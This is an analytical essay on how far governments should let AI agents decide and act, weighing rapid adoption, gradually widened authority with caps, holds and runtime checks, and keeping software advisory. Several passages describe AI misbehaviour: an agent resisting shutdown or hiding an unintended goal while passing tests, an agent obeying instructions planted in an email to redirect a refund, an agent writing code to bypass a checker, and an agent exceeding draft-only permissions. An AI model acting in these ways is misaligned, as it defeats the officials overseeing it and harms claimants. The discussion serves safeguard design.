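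The May version lists authors who worked for governments, the World Bank and the Berlin centre, but its figure that 94 per cent of British civil servants report inefficient processes comes from Appian, which sells process automation software. Procurement now accounts for about a third of public spending. The paper estimates that the share open to procurement could rise to well over half if agent contracts replaced half of routine decision-making and frontline labour, which would give suppliers a much larger market.

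### Backlogs and staff shortages

Supporters argue that people lose money, homes and business while they wait for decisions, and that offices cannot hire enough staff to catch up. In *The agentic state*, Ionan, a former deputy minister in Ukraine, calls talent one of the state's biggest constraints and argues that agents can handle complexity and decisions "at a scale no workforce can match". On this view, caution can also harm people, since a tenant can lose her home because her housing benefit was late as well as because it was wrong.

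The argument also holds only if agents are accurate enough and nothing simpler would clear the queue. Governments could instead drop a requirement or ask for fewer documents, and in some cases they could pay eligible people automatically, without an application, as TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. The 600 simple ones take 20 minutes each and the 400 hard ones take two hours, so the office needs 1,000 hours of work a week. Its staff can work only 900, and the backlog has reached 5,000 hours. If rule-based software settled all the simple claims, it would save 200 hours a week. The office would then have 100 hours a week to spare and clear the backlog in 50 weeks. An agent that also settled half the hard claims would save another 400 hours a week, and the office would clear the backlog in 10 weeks.

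Ordinary automation would therefore work here, but some people would wait almost another year. The agent's extra speed comes entirely from the hard claims, where mistakes are most likely. If it got 10 per cent of those claims wrong and each mistake took four hours to fix, the office would still clear its backlog in about 12 weeks. But 20 people a week would receive a wrong decision, and some of them might not know to complain.

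Ilves and colleagues would reply that few offices can start using rule-based software right away, because their records are incomplete and scattered. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) support this point in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, where they find that large redesigns, such as introducing central registers or shared data standards, can take years or even decades.

Fixed rules also miss relevant circumstances. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could discriminate against women who took maternity leave. An agent might identify the reason for the gap, though programmers could correct the rule once someone pointed out the problem. An office can combine the two by having an agent extract the rent from a messy tenancy agreement and a fixed rule calculate the award. That would save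 much of the reading time without letting the agent decide what anyone receives.

### Citizens' own agents

A writer in Computer Weekly describes how an agent could appeal against a British household's council tax band, which determines its local tax. After one click, the agent would write and submit the letter for about 12p. If everyone could do this, effort would no longer discourage appeals. Supporters of rapid adoption conclude that governments will need their own agents to keep up.

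Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They expect people to apply more often when applying takes less effort. Boston saw this before AI agents existed, when reports to the city rose by 33 per cent after it introduced an app for requesting services. Many offices already run close to capacity, and some benefit budgets are set on the assumption that not everyone who is eligible will claim.

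To find out whether flooding has begun, the researchers used language models to search for affected services in 12 countries and checked the cases themselves. From 2,288 candidate services, they found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where a change in demand was attributed to AI, 58 by officials and the rest by a credible outside source. Some German social courts reported a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025, with some letters running to more than 4,000 pages, and blamed the rise largely on AI-generated claims.

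These cases do not prove that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. The search may also have missed surges that nobody publicly linked to AI. In 87 per cent of the cases, language models helped produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, and people usually handled the rest of the process. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites alone, and they describe the strain so far as moderate.

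Governments have other ways to respond. In 14 cases they made applying harder, in 13 they made small changes to the service, and in 21 they introduced AI tools, mostly for a single step. Fees and compulsory appointments work quickly but keep out poorer and less digitally skilled people. Limiting the number of claims does little about a 4,000-page letter, but a structured form could limit its length. Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to stop most floods, so citizens' agents do not force governments to hand decisions to software.

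A weaker version of the argument still holds, because a government that has not prepared extra capacity will probably protect itself by making its services harder to use. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing by auditing exposed services, adding digital identity checks and clarifying which responses are legal. Government agents could also increase capacity where the law allows them to decide cases, but faster decisions would encourage more applications. Many people will appeal again if a refusal arrives in minutes and another appeal costs 12p.

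### Controlling outcomes instead of steps

Ilves and colleagues would control agents mainly by setting measurable goals. Following every step of a procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, and they point out that a certificate may show only that a company complied with the rules on one day two years ago. Prescribing each step would also remove much of an agent's value, because agents are most useful when they can choose their own steps. Controlling agents through goals works only if officials can define what they want and measure it before too much damage occurs, and if the agent can't meet the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

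The paper's permit example shows how easily a target can go wrong. If an office receives 1,000 applications and only 800 comply with the rules, an agent with a target of approving 90 per cent must approve at least 100 unlawful ones to meet it. A target of deciding 90 per cent within ten days would avoid this problem. The paper also suggests paying suppliers for each compliant permit, with bonuses for low error rates, but a supplier on those terms would earn nothing from a justified refusal. It lists perverse incentives among its unanswered questions.

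Timing is a harder problem. Officials learn within ten days whether a permit was issued quickly, but it may take years to learn whether the building floods. If an agent overlooks a drainage rule in 2 per cent of permits and the first basements flood after 18 months, an office that issues 1,000 permits a month will have issued 18,000 by then, 360 of them faulty.

Ilves and colleagues propose testing changes in a simulation before using them on real cases, which could catch faults that the simulation's designers thought to include. Where a correct answer exists, sampling can also reveal problems early. If specialists re-decided 400 randomly chosen benefit claims each week, they would expect to find about 12 errors if the agent was 97 per cent accurate and 40 if it was 90 per cent accurate, so they could spot a fall of that size within a week. But a group that made 1 per cent of claims would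 supply only about four of the 400, so the specialists would have to sample that group more heavily to notice that the agent was failing it.

People also have a right to a lawful procedure, whatever the result. If an agent refuses a claimant for an illegal reason, she has a grievance even if another rule would have excluded her. Rystrøm, Schmitz and Korgul (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that tests of government agents should examine process and be realistic and specific to public work. They analysed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and found no benchmark that met all their criteria. Outcome targets are therefore a useful addition to limits on an agent's steps, especially when specialists can quickly re-check the decisions, but they can't replace those limits where harm takes years to appear.

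### The cost of waiting

Supporters also warn that governments will fall behind if they delay. "The window for proactive choice is narrower than many government leaders recognize," Ilves, Kilian and their co-authors write in the October version, as ComplexDiscovery reports. They expect private companies to fill the gaps in public services, leaving governments to adopt systems designed for commercial purposes. Ionan predicts that trust in the state will erode as private services improve faster than public ones. In Ibrahim (2026), *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*, industry experts say that faster and more predictable government could give the UAE an economic advantage over other states.

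This argument depends on latecomers being unable to catch up easily, but some of its supporters' own advice suggests that they can. Ilves and colleagues tell governments to watch how private companies use AI and copy what works. A cautious state could watch the UAE in the same way and avoid repeating its mistakes. An early lead could also become a handicap if Ionan is right that the countries with the most advanced digital governments may be the least prepared for agents, because they have to unlearn old habits.

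She replies that institutions need hands-on experience to become informed buyers and cannot get it by watching. The IDB similarly urges Latin American and Caribbean countries to take part now in shaping standards for government agents. Both are good reasons to run pilots and join negotiations early, but neither requires a country to convert half its government in two years. A government with that deadline may have little time to design its own systems and could end up with the commercially designed ones that Ilves and colleagues warn about.

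## The case for widening its authority step by step

Most official guidance falls between rapid adoption and keeping AI advisory. It allows AI agents to act, but limits their authority according to the harm a mistake could do. An agent starts with small tasks whose mistakes staff can easily correct, and officials give it more authority as its record improves. This approach fits poorly with a target like the UAE's, which fixes the share of government that agents will transform before anyone has seen how well they work.

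The main argument for widening an agent's authority step by step is that officials can discover its flaws while its mistakes do little harm. If an agent confuses two people with the same name while it can only draft letters, an official spends a few minutes correcting the draft. If the same mistake first appears after the agent has gained the power to stop pensions, someone loses her income.

### Canada's two principles

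The Government of Canada tells departments to consider agents only if they can define the intended outcome, set explicit limits on decisions, name who is accountable, and test and monitor the risks. It adds the principles of bounded autonomy, which makes harmful actions less likely, and recoverability, which limits the damage when one happens.

Under bounded autonomy, a department limits an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope, and uses rate limits to cap how often it can act. Each agent runs at a labelled permission level, such as "draft only", and shows its users a short, plain-language list of what it can and can't do. The agent's owner is also responsible for any other agents that the agent starts.

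Recoverability requires that staff be able to pause or stop an agent and return its systems to a safe state. The off switch has to be outside the agent, since staff can't rely on a faulty program to turn itself off. If an action can't be fully undone, staff should preview and approve it first. Designers should assume that someone will eventually compromise an agent or its credentials. Managers can check their preparations by measuring how long it takes to pause the agent and fix a mistake, and how many cases the mistake affected.

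The government's example of an agent that wrongly closes cases shows why a department needs both principles. In the safer version, the agent works in draft-only mode and has no permission to change a case's status, but during a surge in demand it triggers closures anyway. The attempt pauses the agent and alerts the team, who find the affected cases in the log and reopen them with a procedure they had already tested. The example is invented, so it illustrates the controls without showing that they work in practice.

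### Singapore's risk factors

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that use AI agents. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

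IMDA's revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). A payroll agent that follows a fixed procedure has a lot of power but little autonomy, while the opposite is true of a research agent that freely explores a read-only archive.

IMDA asks organisations to assess how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The possible harm depends partly on how much error the work tolerates, whether the agent can change data and whether anyone can reverse the changes. The likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outside material. Some tasks will suit fixed-rule software better.

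One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample later |
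| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the first row as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can reset it again, but they can't take back any files he has copied. A government office using the same method would need to consider what someone could do with the result of an action before staff reversed it.

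### How the World Economic Forum chooses tasks

The World Economic Forum and Capgemini developed a method for choosing where to start. Experts scored 70 recurring government functions from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Three criteria measure potential: whether software can do the work, whether it needs an agent rather than simpler automation, and how common or important it is. Three measure practical obstacles, which are poor data, systems that are hard to connect, and staff resistance. The last three measure risk, which covers unfairness, the consequences of errors, and privacy. After averaging each group, the method calculates:

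readiness = potential − (obstacles + risk) ÷ 2

Functions that score above 1.5 are candidates for early use. Those that score from 1.0 to 1.5 need preparation and a phased introduction. Governments should only monitor and test agents for the rest.

| Function | Potential | Obstacles | Risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.17 (high) |
| Benefit calculation and distribution | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.50 (medium) |
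| Payment processing | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 (medium) |
| Eligibility assessment | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 | −0.17 (low) |
| Grant and subsidy allocation | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.33 | −0.67 (low) |

The scores suggest that a benefits office should separate calculating an award from deciding who qualifies. An officer could find a tenant eligible and leave the agent to calculate and pay the award. Ommundsen's *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, part of the Forum's own publicity, is less careful. It describes a hypothetical housing-benefit application that three agencies assess and approve overnight without any employee logging in, even though the Forum ranks eligibility assessment 61st of its 70 functions and coordinating services between agencies 64th.

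The formula also gives little weight to the consequences of errors. This is one of six criteria used to rate obstacles and risk, so moving from the mildest rating to the worst lowers readiness by only half a point. High potential can easily offset that. Cybersecurity monitoring has the same risk score as payment processing, yet it ranks first of all 70. The method is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but an office still needs something like IMDA's questions to decide how much authority an agent should have.

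The Forum recommends adjusting the scores to local conditions, running small pilots with real users and reassessing regularly. It cites Diia.AI, which Ukraine launched on its web portal before extending it to an app with more than 24 million users. When the Forum published its report in April 2026, the assistant had issued over 7,000 income certificates.

### Identities for agents

Limits on an agent depend on knowing which agent is acting. If an agent uses an employee's login, the payment system can't distinguish its payments from the employee's, and the agent gains all of the employee's powers.

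IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify, and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list every agent and its permissions, so that old agents don't stay active unnoticed. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent starts other agents.

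Estonia plans official "AI ID codes" for agents that act for people, companies or organisations, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A user could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. At present, users may have to give an assistant access to everything.

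Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that Estonia's plan would extend its existing system for delegating authority, without making agents legal persons. Some news reports nonetheless presented the plan as legal rights for AI. On 12 November the cabinet approved a bill that would let people register an "agent code" linking them to software that acts for them, according to Teige (2026) in *Estonia's Code for AI*. Such a code could show a tax office whom an agent represents, but it wouldn't settle which of the office's own legal powers an agent may use.

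China released its first national standard for connecting AI agents on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and provides for a single identity system covering all agents. State television said the standard should make it safer for agents to work across domains and cheaper for companies to build them. Estonia's plan focuses more on the person who delegates authority and how much they delegate.

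### Attaching limits to actions

An office can write a limit into an agent's instructions or build it into the systems the agent uses. IMDA prefers building it into the systems, especially for risky actions. Telling an agent never to pay more than €200 makes a larger payment less likely, but a payment system that rejects orders above €200 will block them even if the agent ignores its instructions.

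Offices can combine several kinds of limit:

- **Task permissions** give an agent access for one job and expire when the job ends.
- **Spending caps** limit a single payment, or the total for a day, a claimant or an office.
- **Waiting periods** delay an action so that someone can cancel it.
- **Stop mechanisms** withdraw the agent's credentials and freeze any actions that are still waiting.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in IMDA's case studies, limits its payroll agent in several ways. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use, which expenses qualify and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so nobody can trick it into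 revealing them.

### A refund agent with a cap and a hold

Suppose an agent may pay up to 300 refunds a day, each of up to €200. A malfunction could cost up to €60,000 a day. The office could cap total refunds at €10,000 a day, or hold each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. The table shows how much money would have been paid out by the time staff stopped the agent and cancelled all refunds still on hold.

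| Staff stop the agent | No control | Daily cap | 24-hour hold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of day 1 | €60,000 | €10,000 | €0 | €0 |
| At the end of day 2 | €120,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 | €10,000 |
| At the end of day 7 | €420,000 | €70,000 | €360,000 | €60,000 |

The cap cuts the loss by five-sixths however long the fault lasts. The hold always saves one day's payments, which is the whole loss if staff notice on the first day but only a seventh of it if they take a week. The hold also helps only if somebody is at work to notice the fault. If a fault begins on Friday evening, money starts to leave on Saturday evening, so the office should count the hold in working hours.

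The hold makes every claimant wait an extra day. The delay from the cap depends on the size of ordinary refunds. If they average €30, 300 refunds cost €9,000 and the cap delays nobody. On a busy day with 400 claims, the total would be €12,000, and the cap would make about 67 people wait until the next day.

If all 300 people who claim each day are really owed €200, the cap covers only 50 of them and the queue grows by 250 people a day. The last person to apply on the fifth day would be the 1,500th claimant and would be paid on day 30. The office should therefore set the cap a little above its normal spending and have staff pay any genuine claims that exceed it. Staff would also need to pay genuine claims during a fault, because wrong refunds could use up the day's €10,000 by mid-morning. If the office ran ten such agents, each with its own cap, it could still lose €100,000 a day unless the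 payment system also enforced a limit for the whole office.

### Rules that consider earlier steps

A cap would not stop a fraud made up of small, permitted steps. Suppose the agent reads an email, follows its instructions to change a claimant's bank details, and pays a €150 refund into the new account. The agent may have permission for each step, but the sequence should worry anyone who sees it.

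*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a program outside the agent that checks each action in light of the steps before it. Each rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what other agents have done. The rule returns the probability that the action would break it. Ordinary access control usually checks only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can't tell a normal refund from one that follows a suspicious change of bank details. A rule for the refund office could return a probability of 1 if the agent had changed the account during the same task without an identity check.

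The program combines the results of all the rules into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…

If one rule returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. The program can then block the action or ask for approval, depending on the threshold the office has chosen.

The formula treats the rules as independent. If ten rules each return 0.1 because of the same harmless oddity, the score rises to 0.65 and the program may stop a legitimate payment. A program could prevent every violation by blocking every task, so Kaptein and colleagues aim to complete as much useful work as possible within a fixed risk budget. They present a concept without experiments, and it is unclear how an office would obtain reliable probabilities. An agent that can write and run its own code might also bypass the checker.

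### Proof from outside before an irreversible act

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes leaving the agent free to plan while removing its authority to carry out designated high-risk acts. The idea comes from human institutions, which often require independent evidence before a doctor or financial officer can take a serious action. If a pensions agency adopted the design, an agent would go through four steps to get a pension stopped after a death.

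1. The agent tells a control program what it wants to do. The program replies with a random reference number and a list of the proofs required.
2. The agent asks independent authorities for those proofs. The civil registry might confirm the death, and the identity register might confirm that the dead person is the pensioner. Each authority signs its answer with its own digital key and includes the reference number and an expiry time.
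3. The control program checks the signatures, reference numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses if anything is missing.
4. If the rule permits the act, the program carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It also records the evidence so that others can check the decision later.

A forged death certificate might fool the agent, but it wouldn't produce the registry's signature. But the design can't correct a registry that has recorded the wrong person as dead, because a signature proves only who made a statement. Facts can also change after an authority confirms them, which is why the proofs expire. Collecting the proofs takes time and money, so the design suits pension terminations better than €30 refunds. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype and gives worked examples from medical prescribing and software releases, but reports no field trial.

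### How much evidence is enough

The Government of Canada expects an agent's permissions to grow as confidence in it grows, but doesn't specify how good its record must be. As a rough statistical guide, if specialists check *n* randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 300 error-free decisions to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

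At a 1 per cent error rate, the refund agent would make about three wrong payments a day, worth up to €600. If managers raised its limit from €200 to €2,000, the same error rate could cost €6,000 a day. To keep the possible loss at €600, they would need to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent, which takes ten times as many checks. They should run those checks on large refunds, because a good record on small ones may be a poor guide to the more complicated cases. A new version of the language model would also weaken the old evidence, and IMDA lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review.

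### Small permissions that add up

Critics can argue that limits on single actions miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 claims on an average day and overpays each by €3. Daily spending rises from €9,000 to €9,900, which is still below the cap. Over 250 working days, the office loses €225,000. A dishonest claimant could also split a false €2,000 claim into ten of €200.

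An office can catch both problems if it thinks of them. Random checks would reveal the overpayments, and a monthly limit per person and bank account would stop the split claim. Kaptein and colleagues' proposed shared record could also reveal harm spread across several agents, but only if they all report to it. If a tax office and a benefits office each take a small deduction from the same household, neither may know about the other's deduction. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that his design has a similar gap, because an agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that each pass every test. Step-by-step limits therefore work best against combinations that somebody has foreseen.

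### Permissions that tend to grow

Authority is easier to give an agent than to take back, because a good month is reason enough to raise its limit, while lowering the limit later means finding people who still know how to do the work. In IMDA's framework, most of the examples that describe a change involve giving the agent more authority. Dayos may later let its agent make some of the changes that the company now forbids. Stability Solutions has employees screen messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and it expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

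GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. By the time of IMDA's revised framework, GovTech was starting to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It was also letting agents run some commands in a closed environment without asking permission each time. GovTech tested its safeguards first and had sensible reasons for each change, but a series of such changes can still lead to a level of authority that nobody would have approved at the start.

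Expiry dates on an agent's permissions would help. IMDA recommends permissions that last for a limited time or a single session, and Terminal 3's director has to authorise each payroll run. Every six months, a refund agent's limit could fall from €200 to €50 unless the accountable official signed a renewal based on recent error rates. The renewal might become a formality, but it would still record who approved the higher limit.

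An agent can also gain power without anyone deciding to grant it, as the Canadian agent did through its ticketing system. An office therefore needs to test what an agent can actually do, as well as read its list of permissions, and repeat the test whenever a connected system changes.

### When friction cancels the benefit

Safeguards take up some of the time that agents save. If an official takes ten minutes over a refund, 300 refunds a day take 50 hours of work. Approving the agent's work in two minutes each would take 10 hours and save 40, though an official working that fast may miss many errors. If a proper check takes nine minutes, the office saves only five hours a day, and running the agent may cost more than those hours are worth. IMDA accepts that constant human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

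The office could instead concentrate its checks on the larger refunds. Suppose 240 of the 300 refunds are under €50. The agent could pay these by itself, within the daily cap, while specialists spent ten minutes re-checking each of 30 of them, chosen at random. Officials could spend nine minutes checking each of the other 60 before payment. The checks would take 14 hours, and the office would still save 36 hours.

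GovTech also found that controls can be too cumbersome to use. Its first system for connecting coding agents to approved tools required developers to set up complicated software on their own machines, so it moved to a simpler design. But some safeguards would stop working if they were simplified. If an action needs checks that cost more than the agent saves, the office should leave that action to its staff.

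## The case for keeping it advisory

Other writers would reserve far more actions for people than the few that are too expensive to check. They think software should inform public decisions, but people should make them and carry them out, at least where someone's rights, liberty or life is at stake. The three versions of this view differ in what they rule out.

| Version | What it rules out | Could software award housing benefit by itself? | When the limit would end |
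|---|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous agents | Agents that write and run their own code beyond set constraints | Yes, with fixed tools and some human control | Never |
| Reserved areas | Machine action in listed fields, such as lethal force or refusing benefits | Depends on the list | When lawmakers change the list |
| Advisory by default | Agents that nobody has shown to be safe | Not yet | When someone shows that they are safe |

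Any of these versions can allow a computer to send out the same pension every month, because that program only repeats a decision an official has already made. An agent that reads a claim and sets the award is making a new decision.

### Agents that write their own code

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for the first version in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They sort systems into five levels by how much control people hand over. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

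Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to judge how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create security gaps that its developers did not foresee. The researchers found no clear benefit to justify allowing this, but they reasoned from reported uses and did not measure how often harm occurs.

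They favour "semi-autonomous" systems, which could include the refund agent with a cap and a hold, so their position is compatible with widening an agent's authority step by step, short of the top level. The levels are also a poor guide to harm, because they measure an agent's autonomy but not the power its tools and permissions give it, which IMDA assesses separately.

Their historical example instead supports the second version of the view, which keeps a person between a warning and a weapon. In 1980, US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing the different warning systems. The computers had only given a warning, and none of them wrote its own code.

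### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the best-known case for the third version. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from combining great ability with agency. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off, so a capable agent may resist being switched off. Nobody knows how to write a goal without loopholes. An agent can also behave well in every test despite having learned a goal its developers didn't intend.

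Because AI agents could cause catastrophic harm and nobody can say how likely that is, Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate such risks before taking them. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. It could help researchers and check the actions that other AI systems propose.

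Their later paper explains how this might work. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would label most training text as something a person claimed, so that the system learns to explain human statements without imitating the people who made them. Training would also never reward the system for what its answers cause in the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove that

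probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones that do equally well on the training objective. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times as common, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be no more than one in 10,000. If training could make them 100,000 times as common, the limit would be one in ten. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting both *R* and *C* to be small. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, proposes experiments to test the assumptions in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

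The proof covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of it. A benefits office would mostly worry about honest mistakes, such as reading a flat's whole rent as one tenant's share. The argument from catastrophe is also much stronger for a highly capable agent with access to weapons or power grids than for one that can refund at most €10,000 a day.

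### Discretion, reasons and a hearing

If a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official normally can't delegate it. In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) advises public bodies to ask first whether they have the legal power to decide by machine at all. British law lets civil servants decide in a minister's name, but Sales warns against assuming that this rule covers software.

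Many statutes also give officials discretion, which means they must consider each case on its merits and be ready to depart from their usual policy. When the tenant's back pay made her income look twice as high for a month, an officer could have seen that the money was for earlier months, even if the rules didn't provide for it. Sales thinks software may lawfully assist such an officer, for example by flagging unusual cases, as long as the officer considers the relevant information and has the authority and competence to change the result.

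In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) argues that in many cases a person must also work out the reasons. He relies on an Australian case in which a minister had to consider people's representations about a sacred site but read only a summary. The judges held that the minister had to apply his own mind to the representations. Pasquale worries about a Nevada plan in which software would draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, and a human referee would review and sign them. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

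Nevada's software would only advise, but it could still be unacceptable under Pasquale's argument, since a referee can hardly weigh three hours of evidence and argument in five minutes. If Pasquale is right, keeping software advisory isn't enough, and the law must also protect the official's time to think.

Sales sees a separate value in a hearing because it gives a person the experience of "being listened to by a fellow human being". He adds that software predicting conduct from past behaviour can fail to account for people's ability to change. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, warns that people may have weaker procedural safeguards when AI takes part in a decision than when a civil servant handles the whole process.

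Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the most thorough reply. He doubts that human reasoning is much easier to inspect than a machine's, and notes that officials often act without giving reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street. A claimant may also find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge her life in a few minutes. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would take account of fair procedure, privacy and equality.

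His objection works well against rushed offices, but it doesn't show that a machine can do what a good hearing does. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it, though that person could do so after the machine had decided. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a legal right to challenge such decisions. This would help people like Taylor without requiring an official to decide every case first, but it would help less if they had already lost their homes.

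### Decisions to use force

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants new international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets by themselves once someone has activated them. The user can't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), people must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgement to a machine. A soldier who was a lawful target when someone activated the weapon may have surrendered by the time it strikes.

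The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area and duration, and require human supervision, but not a person's approval of each shot. A ship's automatic defence against missiles could remain in use under those conditions. The ICRC's paper leaves out software that only advises on targets, so it doesn't settle how far officers may rely on such advice.

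Another argument is moral and does not depend on how often machines make mistakes. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls for a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does, so that human beings remain morally responsible for using force. On this view, killing is so grave that someone should have to consider the life at stake and answer for taking it, and a program can do neither. If a program kills a person because he matches a target profile, nobody has decided that he in particular should die.

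Critics can reply that gunners often can't see whom they kill, and that soldiers sometimes kill out of fear or revenge. If a machine would spare 50 civilians whom soldiers would have killed, the families of those 50 would have good reason to prefer the machine. Defenders of the moral argument have to accept that their position might lead to more deaths. They can answer that a gunner at least chooses a particular target at a particular time, and that wars might become more frequent or harder to control if killing no longer required anyone's judgement. The moral argument is much weaker when a weapon shoots down a missile, because no person is the target and a delay could kill the crew.

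### Comparing officials with software

Advocates of human decisions sometimes compare an actual machine with an ideal official. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that both individual judgement and group decisions in public administration have well-documented sources of error. Preferring people can therefore lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. Huq reports that the people who then chose where to look found far fewer defective pipes.

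But the Flint tool gave advice, so its success is no reason to let software act. Huq cites an estimate by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes that using a machine's predictions could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20 to 10 per cent, but a judge could use those predictions and still make the decision. A fair evaluation of software that acts therefore has to compare it with officials who have the software's advice.

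Suppose officials working alone get 80 of 1,000 claims wrong and the software gets 40 wrong. If officials who see its advice correct 20 of its mistakes and wrongly overrule it ten times, they make 30 mistakes, fewer than either alone. If they correct only five and wrongly overrule it 25 times, they make 60. Keeping a person in charge would cause 20 more mistakes than letting the software decide alone, and claimants would also wait longer.

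Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which such comparisons tend to leave out. They have a point when the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as whether to excuse a late claim from someone whose child has just died, but their objection has little force on a question of fact, such as whether a tenant pays £600 or £1,200 in rent.

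### Decisions in the citizen's favour

The argument from dignity is weakest when software gives people what they asked for. A tenant who receives her full award on the day she applies doesn't need to change an official's mind, and she avoids explaining her finances to a stranger. Pasquale accepts automation for simple, low-stakes decisions such as fishing licences, as long as people can appeal to a person reasonably soon.

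An office could therefore let software grant claims but never refuse or reduce them. Under that rule, the software could have paid the tenant's £300 each month but could not have stopped it after her back pay arrived. The rule would need to treat a partial award as a refusal, because someone who claims £600 and receives £300 has been refused half her claim.

Some approvals also hurt other people. A building given planning permission can block a neighbour's light, and a gun licence can endanger a family. When a fund can pay for only 100 grants, giving one to the wrong applicant denies it to another. A mistaken payment can even harm the recipient if the office later demands the money back.

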